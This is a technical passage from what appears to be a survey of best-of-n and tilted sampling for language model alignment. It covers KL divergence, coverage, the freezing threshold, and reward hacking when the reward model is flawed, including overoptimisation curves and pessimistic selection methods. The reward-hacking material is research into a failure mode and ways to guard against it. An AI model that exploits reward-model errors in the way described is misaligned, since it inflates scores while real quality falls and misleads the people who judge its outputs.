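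Heavy upper tails would be worse than any of these. If the density of rewards falls only as exp(−r) for r > 0, then at λ = 0.5 the KL divergence is only 0.31, but C is infinite. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution does not exist because its total weight is infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) looked for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with the reward model Starling 7B. The evidence mostly favoured light tails, although one outlier left some doubt. Random sequences are also unlike the text a base model writes.

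The normal formula also fails if the base model gives only a few distinct answers to a prompt. With ten equally likely answers, C cannot exceed 10, but exp(λ²σ²) keeps rising with λ. The ESS also counts repeated copies of an answer separately, so a high ESS may come from very few different texts.

Estimating the KL divergence from a batch's weights requires no assumptions about the distribution's shape, but the estimate can never exceed log n, where n is the number of samples. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), which steers a molecule generator, used 2,048 samples, so its limit was 7.6. As the tilt became stronger, a few samples held most of the weight, and the paper warns that its divergence estimates are then probably too low.

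### Pass or fail

For programming and mathematics, the reward is often 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Passing outputs then have weight exp(λ) and failing ones have weight 1. If k of n outputs pass,

ESS = (k exp(λ) + n − k)² / (k exp(2λ) + n − k),

which tends to k as λ grows. With a pass rate of p, the ESS therefore settles at about np however large λ becomes. A batch of 1,000 with a 5% pass rate keeps about 50 effective samples. The target becomes the base model restricted to passing outputs, with a KL divergence of log(1/p) and a coverage of 1/p, so exp(KL) and C agree. As in the earlier example with rare excellent answers, the ESS is misleadingly high if no output passes, but about 3/p samples reduce the chance of this to 5%.

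Here, length matters only through its effect on the pass rate p. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and a single mistake is fatal, p is 37% for 100 steps, 1.8% for 400 and 0.004% for 1,000. The number of samples needed again grows exponentially with length, from about 3 to 56 and then 23,000. This growth rate is very sensitive to the accuracy of each step. The pass rate falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

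Experiments confirm that pass rates fall as outputs get longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and their accuracy still fell on longer tasks. However, *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles cluster at a few hard steps, so p may depend more on the number of hard steps than on T.

Data on AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many actions) allow a test of the exponential form, although length in these data is the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about one third as long as those it completes half of the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that they were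 one sixth to one quarter as long, so success falls more gradually with length than a constant failure rate implies.

Later analyses replaced the exponential with a Weibull curve, p = exp(−(t/s)^k), where p is the pass rate, t is the task length and s sets the scale. When k is below one, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Kwa and colleagues' measurements imply about 0.6 to 0.8. If an agent passes half of the tasks of a given length, a constant failure rate means it passes about one in 1,000 tasks that are ten times as long, while k = 0.7 means it passes about one in 32.

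The gentler curve may not apply to any single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that data from many tasks cannot distinguish a falling failure rate within tasks from differences in difficulty between them, since averaging exponential curves with different rates also produces a gradual decline. In best-of-n, if half of the tasks have a pass rate of 50% and the rest 0.01%, the average is about 25%, but the harder half still need about 10,000 samples each.

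### When KL divergence grows but the need for samples does not

A KL divergence that grows in proportion to length does not prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on graph-reasoning problems of three different lengths. They treated each trained model as the base model and the distribution of its training data as the target. The KL divergence between the two grew linearly with length. They also measured the coverage profile, the probability that an output from the target has a density ratio of at least n. Unlike the coverage C, the coverage profile is an error rate, and it determines how often best-of-n fails. The profile did not depend on length, and best-of-n succeeded despite the large divergence.

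The exp(KL) rule requires the tail condition. Long texts with independent steps meet this condition, so the number of samples needed for additive rewards does grow exponentially, as the table shows. The condition can fail when a few outputs have enormous density ratios. Suppose that 5% of the target's outputs have a log-ratio of 400 and the rest have one near zero. The KL divergence is again 20, but a handful of samples is enough to represent the other 95%.

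## What best-of-n can reach with n samples

Best-of-n assigns no weights that could collapse, but it has the same limit as importance sampling. If a set of outputs has probability q under the base model, a batch of n samples includes one of them with probability at most nq. Any method that returns one of the n samples can therefore multiply the probability of an output by at most n. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor, so it is at most log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 13.8 for a million. Going beyond this limit requires sampling from a different model, such as one trained on the outputs selected in an earlier round.

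### The distribution of the winner

Suppose rewards are continuous, so ties never occur, and let F(r) be the share of base-model outputs that score below r. The winner scores below r only if all n samples do, which happens with probability F(r)^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's reward, nF(r)^(n−1)f(r), where f is the density of rewards under the base model. Dividing by f(r) gives the density ratio, nF(r)^(n−1).

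The KL divergence is easiest to compute from the percentile u = F(r), which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. The winner's percentile has density nu^(n−1), and the logarithm of the density ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula does not depend on the distribution of rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula from the maximum of n exponential random variables. For large n, the divergence is about one less than its upper bound of log n, because the density ratio approaches n only at the highest percentiles. The coverage is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

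For language models, this formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Papers on alignment often treated it as exact. It isn't exact because a language model has a finite set of possible outputs and can produce the same one twice. Suppose a model has only two outputs, both equally likely. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and grows without limit.

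The formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws give the same text. It is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers but inaccurate for short factual ones. In tests with Gemma 9B, Beirami and colleagues found that for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" the formula's value was well above the true value at n = 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the base model's probability of the returned output. Published comparisons that rely on the formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base model, and so understate how much reward best-of-n gains for a given divergence.

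A common measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the method's output scores higher than a single base-model output, with ties counting half. For best-of-n it is at most n/(n + 1). Without ties, each of the n samples and the opposing output is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate, and in the two-output example it never exceeds 75%. With continuous rewards, it is 91% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100, so further improvement barely changes it. The win rate also depends on the same reward model that chose the output, and if that model is flawed, a large n can make the real quality worse.

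### The gain for normal rewards

The average reward keeps rising with n, but very slowly. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of outputs more than xσ above the mean is roughly exp(−x²/2). This equals 1/n at x = √(2 log n), so the best of n outputs scores about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The table compares this approximation, in units of σ, with the exact average gain and with the largest gain any method can achieve at the same KL divergence.

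| n | √(2 log n) | Average gain of best-of-n | KL | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 4.05 |

The approximation is always too high. *Sample, Don't Search* gives the main correction, which is to subtract (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)), or 0.60 at n = 1,000. Doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the average gain by only 0.19σ. An average gain of three standard deviations takes about 440 outputs, four takes about 18,000, and five takes about two million. These output counts are five to seven times those from the exp(KL) rule, which is accurate only on a logarithmic scale.

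Best-of-n stays below the log n limit on KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues also analysed a method that keeps drawing until an output reaches a fixed reward. If a share w of base-model outputs qualifies, this method takes 1/w draws on average and has a KL divergence of log(1/w), so it reaches the limit. With normally distributed rewards and an average of 1,000 draws, it gains 3.37σ, compared with 3.24σ for best-of-1,000. It gains more from the same average number of draws, but it moves further from the base model for the same gain.

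### How close it comes to the best trade-off

According to the table, best-of-n achieves 92% to 95% of the largest possible gain at its own divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, made this comparison for real reward models. They first prove an exact formula for the gain of the tilted distribution,

gain = (KL(p_λ‖p) + KL(p‖p_λ))/λ,

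which holds for any distribution of rewards. For normal rewards, each divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the gain is λσ², as before. The gain and the KL divergence can both be estimated from base-model samples alone, without training anything.

The two test tasks were summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B and answering prompts designed to elicit harmful text with Zephyr-7B. For n from 1 to 10,000, the reward from best-of-n was at or near the estimated maximum for its divergence. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO gained far less reward at the same divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings.

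The evidence is weaker at the upper end of that range. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the optimum by reweighting 10,000 base-model outputs per prompt, so the estimated reward cannot exceed that of the best output, and the estimated divergence cannot exceed log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. At high reward strength, the weights collapse, so the estimated curve for the optimum is close to a best-of-10,000 result. The researchers note that their estimates converge slowly there.

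With only a few possible outputs, best-of-n can be far from optimal. An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has three outputs with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.277, at a KL divergence of 0.60. The tilted distribution with the same divergence reaches 0.373, so best-of-5 achieves two thirds of the gain possible at that divergence. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so it shifts a lot of probability to the middle output, even though that output's reward is much closer to the worst than to the best.

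### Long outputs

With a KL budget of δ per token and n = exp(Tδ), best-of-n matches the average reward of the optimal policy for long outputs, as the previous section explained. Yang and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the output length T, tends to zero as T grows. They assume a memoryless base model, which draws each token independently from the same distribution, and an additive reward, which is the sum of a fixed, bounded score for each token.

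This is because a text of T tokens drawn from the base model has token frequencies q with probability roughly exp(−T × KL(q‖p)), where p here is the base model's distribution over single tokens. A batch of exp(Tδ) texts therefore contains almost every set of frequencies whose divergence from p is below δ, and almost none above it. Best-of-n picks the text whose frequencies have the highest reward within that range, and these are the frequencies of the tilted distribution.

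For a fixed n, the per-token budget is (log n)/T, which shrinks as the text length T grows. The table shows the result for n = 1,000 when half of the base model's tokens are good and the reward is the number of good tokens.

| T | Budget per token | Good tokens, optimal policy | Good tokens, best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.691 | 99.97% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.069 | 68% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 56% | 55% |

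For texts ten tokens long, 1,000 draws nearly exhaust the 1,024 possibilities, but for texts 1,000 tokens long, choosing the best of 1,000 draws raises the share of good tokens by only five percentage points.

The dilution occurs because best-of-n chooses only once, among complete responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares this with choosing each token separately from n candidates. In the example above, choosing from two candidates per token makes 75% of the tokens good, and choosing from ten makes 99.9% good, regardless of the response's length. Choosing token by token requires a reward model that can score each token as it is generated.

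Most reward models are not additive. If the spread of their scores does not grow with answer length, best-of-1,000 gains about 3.2σ for both short and long answers.

The theorem also allows best-of-n and the target to differ over whole outputs, because it divides their divergence by T. With normally distributed rewards and a target whose KL divergence is log n, the divergence of best-of-n from the target is 0.77 at n = 1,000 and 1.07 at n = 1,000,000. If n = exp(Tδ), this divergence grows roughly like half the logarithm of T, so the divergence per token still approaches zero.

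For some rewards the match is much closer. Yang and colleagues generated base distributions and rewards at random, with vocabularies of more than 1,000 tokens, and the divergence never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000. The choice of random rewards may explain this, because the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the exponential F for which best-of-n and tilting coincide. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* analyses this reward for d equally likely outputs and finds a divergence of about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is 0.000016 for n = 10 and d = 100.

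### Soft best-of-n and the freezing threshold

Soft best-of-n has a second setting, the reward strength λ, but n limits how much λ can do. Suppose again that rewards are normal, and write τ = λσ. A batch contains roughly n exp(−x²/2) outputs near x standard deviations above the mean, and each has weight exp(τx). Together they have a weight of about

exp(log n − x²/2 + τx),

which is largest at x = τ, where the typical outputs of the tilted distribution lie. But the batch has outputs there only if n exp(−τ²/2) is greater than one, which means τ < √(2 log n).

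Below this threshold, soft best-of-n tracks the tilted distribution, and its average reward rises with λ. Above it, the tilted distribution's peak lies beyond the highest reward in the batch, so the weight falls on the top few outputs and the average reward stays near σ√(2 log n), the value for best-of-n. For normal rewards, the tilted distribution's KL divergence is τ²/2, which equals log n exactly at the threshold.

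The thresholds are the values of √(2 log n) in the table of gains. With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, raising λ beyond about 3.7 has little effect. Because τ² must stay below 2 log n, doubling the largest usable λ requires raising n to the fourth power, from 1,000 to 10^12.

Physicists know this transition from the random energy model, Derrida's 1980 simplified model of a disordered magnet. It has 2^N states whose energies are independent normal draws with variance N/2, and each state has weight exp(−energy/temperature). *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model* gives the critical temperature as 1/(2√(log 2)). With n = 2^N, σ² = N/2 and λ = 1/temperature, this is λσ = √(2 log n). Below that temperature, the system freezes into its lowest-energy states. Its free energy, which corresponds to 1/λ times the logarithm of the total weight, then stays constant, as *Theory and Experiments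 for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) sets out.

In the frozen phase, a finite number of weights dominate however large n is, according to *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics*, but one output does not immediately take all the weight. The sum of the squared weights, or 1/ESS, is the probability that two independent picks from the same batch coincide. *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass* (2017) relates this sum to the ratio of the threshold to τ, and for large n its average is 1 − √(2 log n)/τ. At twice the threshold, two picks coincide about half the time. But the top outputs have similar rewards, typically about σ/√(2 log n) apart, so with n = 1,000 the average reward is only about 0.1σ below that of best-of-n.

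The ESS of a single batch falls well before τ reaches the threshold. When τ is between half the threshold and the threshold, the ESS is roughly exp((√(2 log n) − τ)²), which is about 4 for n = 1,000 and τ = 2.5. An ESS this low is a serious problem for estimating averages from one batch. It matters less for soft best-of-n, which returns one output per batch, because its outputs across many requests with fresh batches can still follow the target.

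### How fast soft best-of-n converges

The bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, log(1 + (C − 1)/n), shows how fast soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution. With normal rewards, C = exp(τ²), which gives the following values for n = 1,000.

| τ | KL from base model to target | Bound on KL from soft best-of-n to target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
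| 3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The bound is useful only while τ is clearly below √(log n), which is 2.6 here. At τ = 3, the target is still reachable according to the threshold, but the bound guarantees little. At τ = 4, the bound is larger than the divergence of the base model itself.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the same paper gives a simpler bound, sinh²(λ/2)/n. The divergence is therefore at most ε whenever λ ≤ log(1 + 4nε), which allows λ up to 6.0 for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The average reward falls short of the target's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M + 1 is the largest density ratio of any output. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and λ = 6, M is about 5, so the shortfall at n = 1,000 is at most 0.5%.

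The paper also states a lower bound, under which the probabilities differ from the target's by at least a multiple of 1/√n and the KL divergence cannot fall faster than 1/n. An example with two equally likely outputs, weighted 3 and 1, contradicts this. The target gives the better output 75% of the time, while soft best-of-n returns it 62.5% of the time at n = 2, 69.4% at n = 4 and 72.4% at n = 8. The error roughly halves each time n doubles, so it falls like 1/n. For small errors, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls like 1/n².

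The same holds for any fixed λ and bounded reward. For large n, soft best-of-n returns an output y with about 1 + (C − ρ(y))/n times its target probability, where ρ(y) is the ratio of y's target probability to its base probability. Outputs with a ratio above C are therefore returned slightly too rarely, and those below C slightly too often. The upper bound still holds but is loose once n is well above C.

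With additive rewards, the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with text length. If tokens are independent, coverage multiplies across them, so a text of T tokens has C = C₁^T, where C₁ is the coverage for one token. The bound becomes log(1 + (C₁^T − 1)/n), and n must grow like C₁^T to keep it small. The paper prints (C₁ − 1)^T in place of C₁^T − 1, which cannot be right. With n = 1, the method returns a base-model output, whose divergence from the target grows with T, but the printed bound would tend to zero as T grows whenever C₁ is below 2.

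Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the distance from the base model instead. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model is at most

log(n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−λ))).

This is zero at λ = 0, close to λ while λ is well below log n, and never more than log n. For n = 1,000, it is 1.99 at λ = 2 and 6.86 at λ = 10.

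Aminian and colleagues replace each reward by its percentile among base-model outputs, which makes rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and changes the freezing threshold. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution is then about log λ − 1 for large λ, so it reaches log n when λ is about 2.7n. With 1,000 outputs, this threshold is about 2,700. A λ of 100 is far below it, although the same λ would be far above the threshold for normal rewards with σ = 1.

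## When the reward model is wrong

The limits on best-of-n described in the previous section are a drawback only if outputs with higher scores are better. A reward model makes mistakes, and picking the highest of many scores favours the outputs it overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when selection goes so far that quality falls while the score keeps rising.

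Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts on pairs of answers. When best-of-n used one of the smaller models, the true reward first rose with n and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the true reward followed the curve

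d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Since the divergence grows only like log n, the decline is slow. If the best n is 100, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost only at an n of about five million.

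Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the score is a real improvement, so quality keeps rising with n. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they were more robust.

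More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard, and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward for any n up to 8,192 grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. In their theory, growth is slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. If true rewards are independent normal draws, no method that relies on these data can therefore gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). It follows that the KL divergence worth using grows like log M, and the useful n grows like a power of M.

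### The regret of best-of-n

Huang and colleagues analyse the problem without assuming a particular distribution of rewards. Let r*(y) be the true reward and r(y) the reward model's score, both between 0 and R_max. The reward model's mean squared error on base-model outputs is

ε² = E_p[(r(y) − r*(y))²].

The benchmark is a comparator, which can be any distribution over outputs that one would like to match. C now denotes the comparator's coverage. The regret is the comparator's average true reward minus that of the method. For best-of-n, once n is at least of order C·L, the regret is at most a constant times

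R_max·C·L/n + √(nε²), where L = log(R_max/ε).

The part of the loss that shrinks as n grows comes from not finding good outputs. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction CL/n of the comparator's outputs have a density ratio above n/L. Rejection sampling from a batch of n can imitate the comparator almost perfectly on the rest, and best-of-n always scores at least as high as any other way of choosing from the same batch. Apart from errors in the scores, best-of-n therefore falls short of the comparator by at most about R_max·CL/n.

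The loss from those errors is the part that rises with n. If ρ is the density ratio of best-of-n to the base model, the average error in the score of the returned output is E_p[ρ·|r − r*|]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E_p[ρ²]·ε²). E_p[ρ²] is the coverage of best-of-n, which is at most n, so the average error is at most √(nε²).

With an unlucky pattern of errors, the loss can come close to this bound. Suppose ε = 0.01 and 1% of outputs score slightly above all the others but are worse by 0.1. Best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, so it loses 0.063 on average, compared with a bound of 0.1. If instead one output in 10,000 scores highest but is worse by 1, the mean squared error is the same, and best-of-10,000 loses 0.63 on average.

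The table shows both costs for C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, leaving out L and constant factors.

| n | Cost of not finding good outputs | Cost of score errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In general, the best n is of order (R_max·C·L/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (R_max·C·L·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √(Cε²)/4, however much computation it uses. That limit is proportional to ε, while the best-of-n bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from the logarithm. Making the reward model's error ten times smaller therefore divides the limit by ten, but the best-of-n bound by only about five.

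A tighter proof could not close this gap. For every n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with small C on which best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3) or more. The hard problem may depend on n, so the theorem shows that C and ε alone are not enough to choose a good n, but it leaves open whether tuning n on the problem at hand would work.

In best-of-n, n sets both the size of the search and how far the result can move from the base model. A larger batch is more likely to contain a rare excellent output, but also a rare output that the reward model overrates.

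The conflict is mild if the comparator's density ratio never exceeds a moderate C_max. The regret from not finding good outputs then falls like exp(−n/C_max), so an n of about C_max·L is enough, and the total regret is of order √(C_max·ε²·L). The main example is a pass-or-fail task where the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers. C and C_max then both equal one over the pass rate, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. For a tilted distribution, C_max can be far larger than C.

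### Weights that grow linearly

Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two roles of n. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-square divergence, which punishes large density ratios much more severely. Let β be the price of this divergence, in the convention that includes a factor of one half. The distribution that maximises the average score minus the penalty has the density ratio

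ρ(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where the cutoff c makes ρ average one under the base model. Outputs that score below c get no weight, and above c the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The method samples from this distribution as follows.

1. Draw n outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c for which the weights average one over the batch. After sorting the scores, this takes a single pass.
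3. Go through a batch of n outputs in order, accepting each with probability max(0, r(y) − c)/(R_max − c), and return the first one accepted.
4. If every output fails, return one more draw from the base model.

The theory uses a fresh batch in the third step. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch and fell back on best-of-n if no output passed.

For the four outputs with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the first section, β = 1 gives c = 2/3. With R_max = 3, the method accepts them with probabilities 0%, 14%, 57% and 100%. Their shares of the target are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%, compared with 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% for exponential weights with λ = 1.

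The largest possible density ratio is (R_max − c)/β. Since max(0, r − c) averages β and is never less than r − c, the cutoff c is at least the average score minus β. This means c is at least −β, so no density ratio can exceed 1 + R_max/β. With exponential weights, the ratio can be as large as exp(R_max/β) if almost all outputs score near zero. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

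The lower limit has two advantages. Coverage cannot exceed the largest density ratio, so the ESS stays above about n/(1 + R_max/β) for large n, and the weights do not collapse once n is well above R_max/β. Errors in the scores also do limited damage, because no overrated output can become more than 1 + R_max/β times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that, for n at least of order R_max/β times a logarithm, the regret is at most a constant times

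√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

Here βC is the regret from staying too close to the base model, and ε²/β is the regret from trusting wrong scores. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, so the regret matches the limit for any method up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.09, about half the 0.19 for best-of-n, but this comparison is rough because it leaves out constants. The required n is of order R_max·√C/ε, again times a logarithm. Any method that reaches the limit needs at least about 1/ε samples.

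The bound does not depend on n, so drawing more samples cannot weaken the guarantee. Actual quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

### Results on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew about 20,000 answers per problem and took batches of 8,192 from them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to each of two base models, with the reward models in order of size.

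| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

The standard errors are about one point for Phi-3-Mini and two for Mistral-7B. With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n did worse than a single draw from the base model, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented the loss. With ARMO-RM, the largest, InferenceTimePessimism gave up a sizeable part of the gain from best-of-n on Mistral-7B. On a GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answers above every incorrect one, so a very large n was safe and caution only made the results worse.

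The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at 8,192. They found that best-of-n with a tuned n performed about as well. This agrees with their theory, which says that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they are on GSM8K. The experiments therefore show that InferenceTimePessimism is a safer way to use a large batch, but not that it beats best-of-n with a small, carefully chosen n.

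Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the method too conservative because it restrains all unusual outputs, including good ones. They instead lower the scores of individual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers and use its prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers, as the penalty. On GSM8K with OASST and Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-n reached 79.3% accuracy at its best n and 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it reached 82.6% at its best n and 81.1% at n = 512.

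However, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty gave 81.3% and 80.3%, so most of the benefit came from preferring typical answers. On BigBench-Hard, whose reasoning tasks are unlike the network's training problems, results with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while results with the penalty alone stayed above 22%.

### Measuring success by win rate

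Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable view of best-of-n by measuring regret in win rate against the base model instead of in true reward. They do so because people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them in pairs, and reward models learn from such comparisons, so it is unclear what a numerical true reward would mean.

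They also measure the reward model's error differently, using ε_pw, the share of pairs of base-model outputs that the reward model ranks wrongly. A pair tied under either the true reward or the reward model, but not both, counts as half. In general, neither ε_pw nor the mean squared error ε² bounds the other. Doubling every score changes ε² but not ε_pw or the output that best-of-n picks. If most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their order, so ε_pw can be large while ε² is small.

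For the distance between comparator and base model, they use E_M, the share of the comparator's probability that is lost when its density ratio is cut off at M. With ℓ = log(1/ε_pw), the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

n·ε_pw·ℓ + E_(n/ℓ).

The first part arises because best-of-n can multiply the probability of a wrongly ranked output by n. The second is the part of the comparator that n samples cannot reach. Every method has regret at least of order M·ε_pw + E_M on some problems, where M minimizes this sum. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches that limit up to a logarithm, so no other method can do much better in this setting.

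| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared error, ε² | Share of pairs ranked wrongly, ε_pw |
| Distance of comparator | Coverage, C | Probability lost at a cutoff, E_M |
| Cost of errors | √(nε²) | n·ε_pw, times a logarithm |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithm |

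The two results do not contradict each other. The hard problems of Huang and colleagues depend on rare outputs with very different true rewards, which matter for the average reward but hardly affect the win rate. An output that beats 99% of base-model outputs has a win rate of 99%, whether it is slightly or vastly better. The objective should therefore depend on the use. Win rate suits everyday questions where people simply prefer one answer to another. It is a poor measure when a few outputs are dangerous, because a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one.

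The favourable result also requires a very accurate reward model. If the model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, n·ε_pw reaches one at n = 5. Regret in win rate cannot exceed one, so the bound gives no information about larger batches.

Reward hacking is still possible when the goal is win rate, if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing n outputs and returning one at random from the top n/M by score. As n grows, this tends to the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its scores, so the density ratio tends to M. With M = 20 and n = 1,000, the method picks at random from the top 50. Judged by the reward model, its win rate is about 97.5%, compared with 95% for best-of-20. The regret is at most of order E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/n, which does not rise with n. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a regret many times larger when the goal is win rate, even with the best β. They have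 not tested their method in experiments, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a win rate that falls as n grows is not a concern.

### When a small n protects

A small n protects against outputs that are rare, bad and highly scored. If the base model writes a seriously harmful answer once in a million times, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000 times, however badly the reward model errs. The same bound holds for soft best-of-n. When its weights collapse, soft best-of-n falls short of the tilted distribution, which helps if that distribution is past the point where true reward peaks.

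The same limit applies to rare good outputs, so a small n is a disadvantage only when high scores can be trusted. That holds if the reward comes from a reliable check, such as a proof checker, or if the errors behave like independent normal noise. With noise as large as the variation in true reward, best-of-10 gains 1.1σ in true reward and best-of-1,000 gains 2.3σ, so stopping at ten gives up about half the improvement. The loss in win rate is much smaller, because best-of-10 already reaches 91% with a perfect reward model.

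Telling these cases apart requires some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues use such measurements to choose n, or to choose λ for soft best-of-n at a fixed n. They state as a theorem that, for every reward, the average true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. This holds if true quality has at most one turning point as a function of the score, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose outputs are good if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 30% at n = 20 and 99% at n = 500. Someone who raised n until quality began to fall would stop near n = 3 and miss the much better results at large n.

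## Raising the reward strength in stages

When high scores are reliable, the remaining obstacle is the distance between the base model and the target. "Tempering" can refer to two ways of dealing with it. One is to use a smaller λ. With normally distributed rewards, halving λ divides the KL divergence by four, so starting from τ = 4, the number of samples needed falls from about 3,000 to 7. But this changes the target, and the average gain in reward falls from 4σ to 2σ.

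The other way keeps the target and approaches it through intermediate ones. These are tilted distributions whose reward strength rises from zero to λ in K stages,

0 = λ_0 < λ_1 < … < λ_K = λ.

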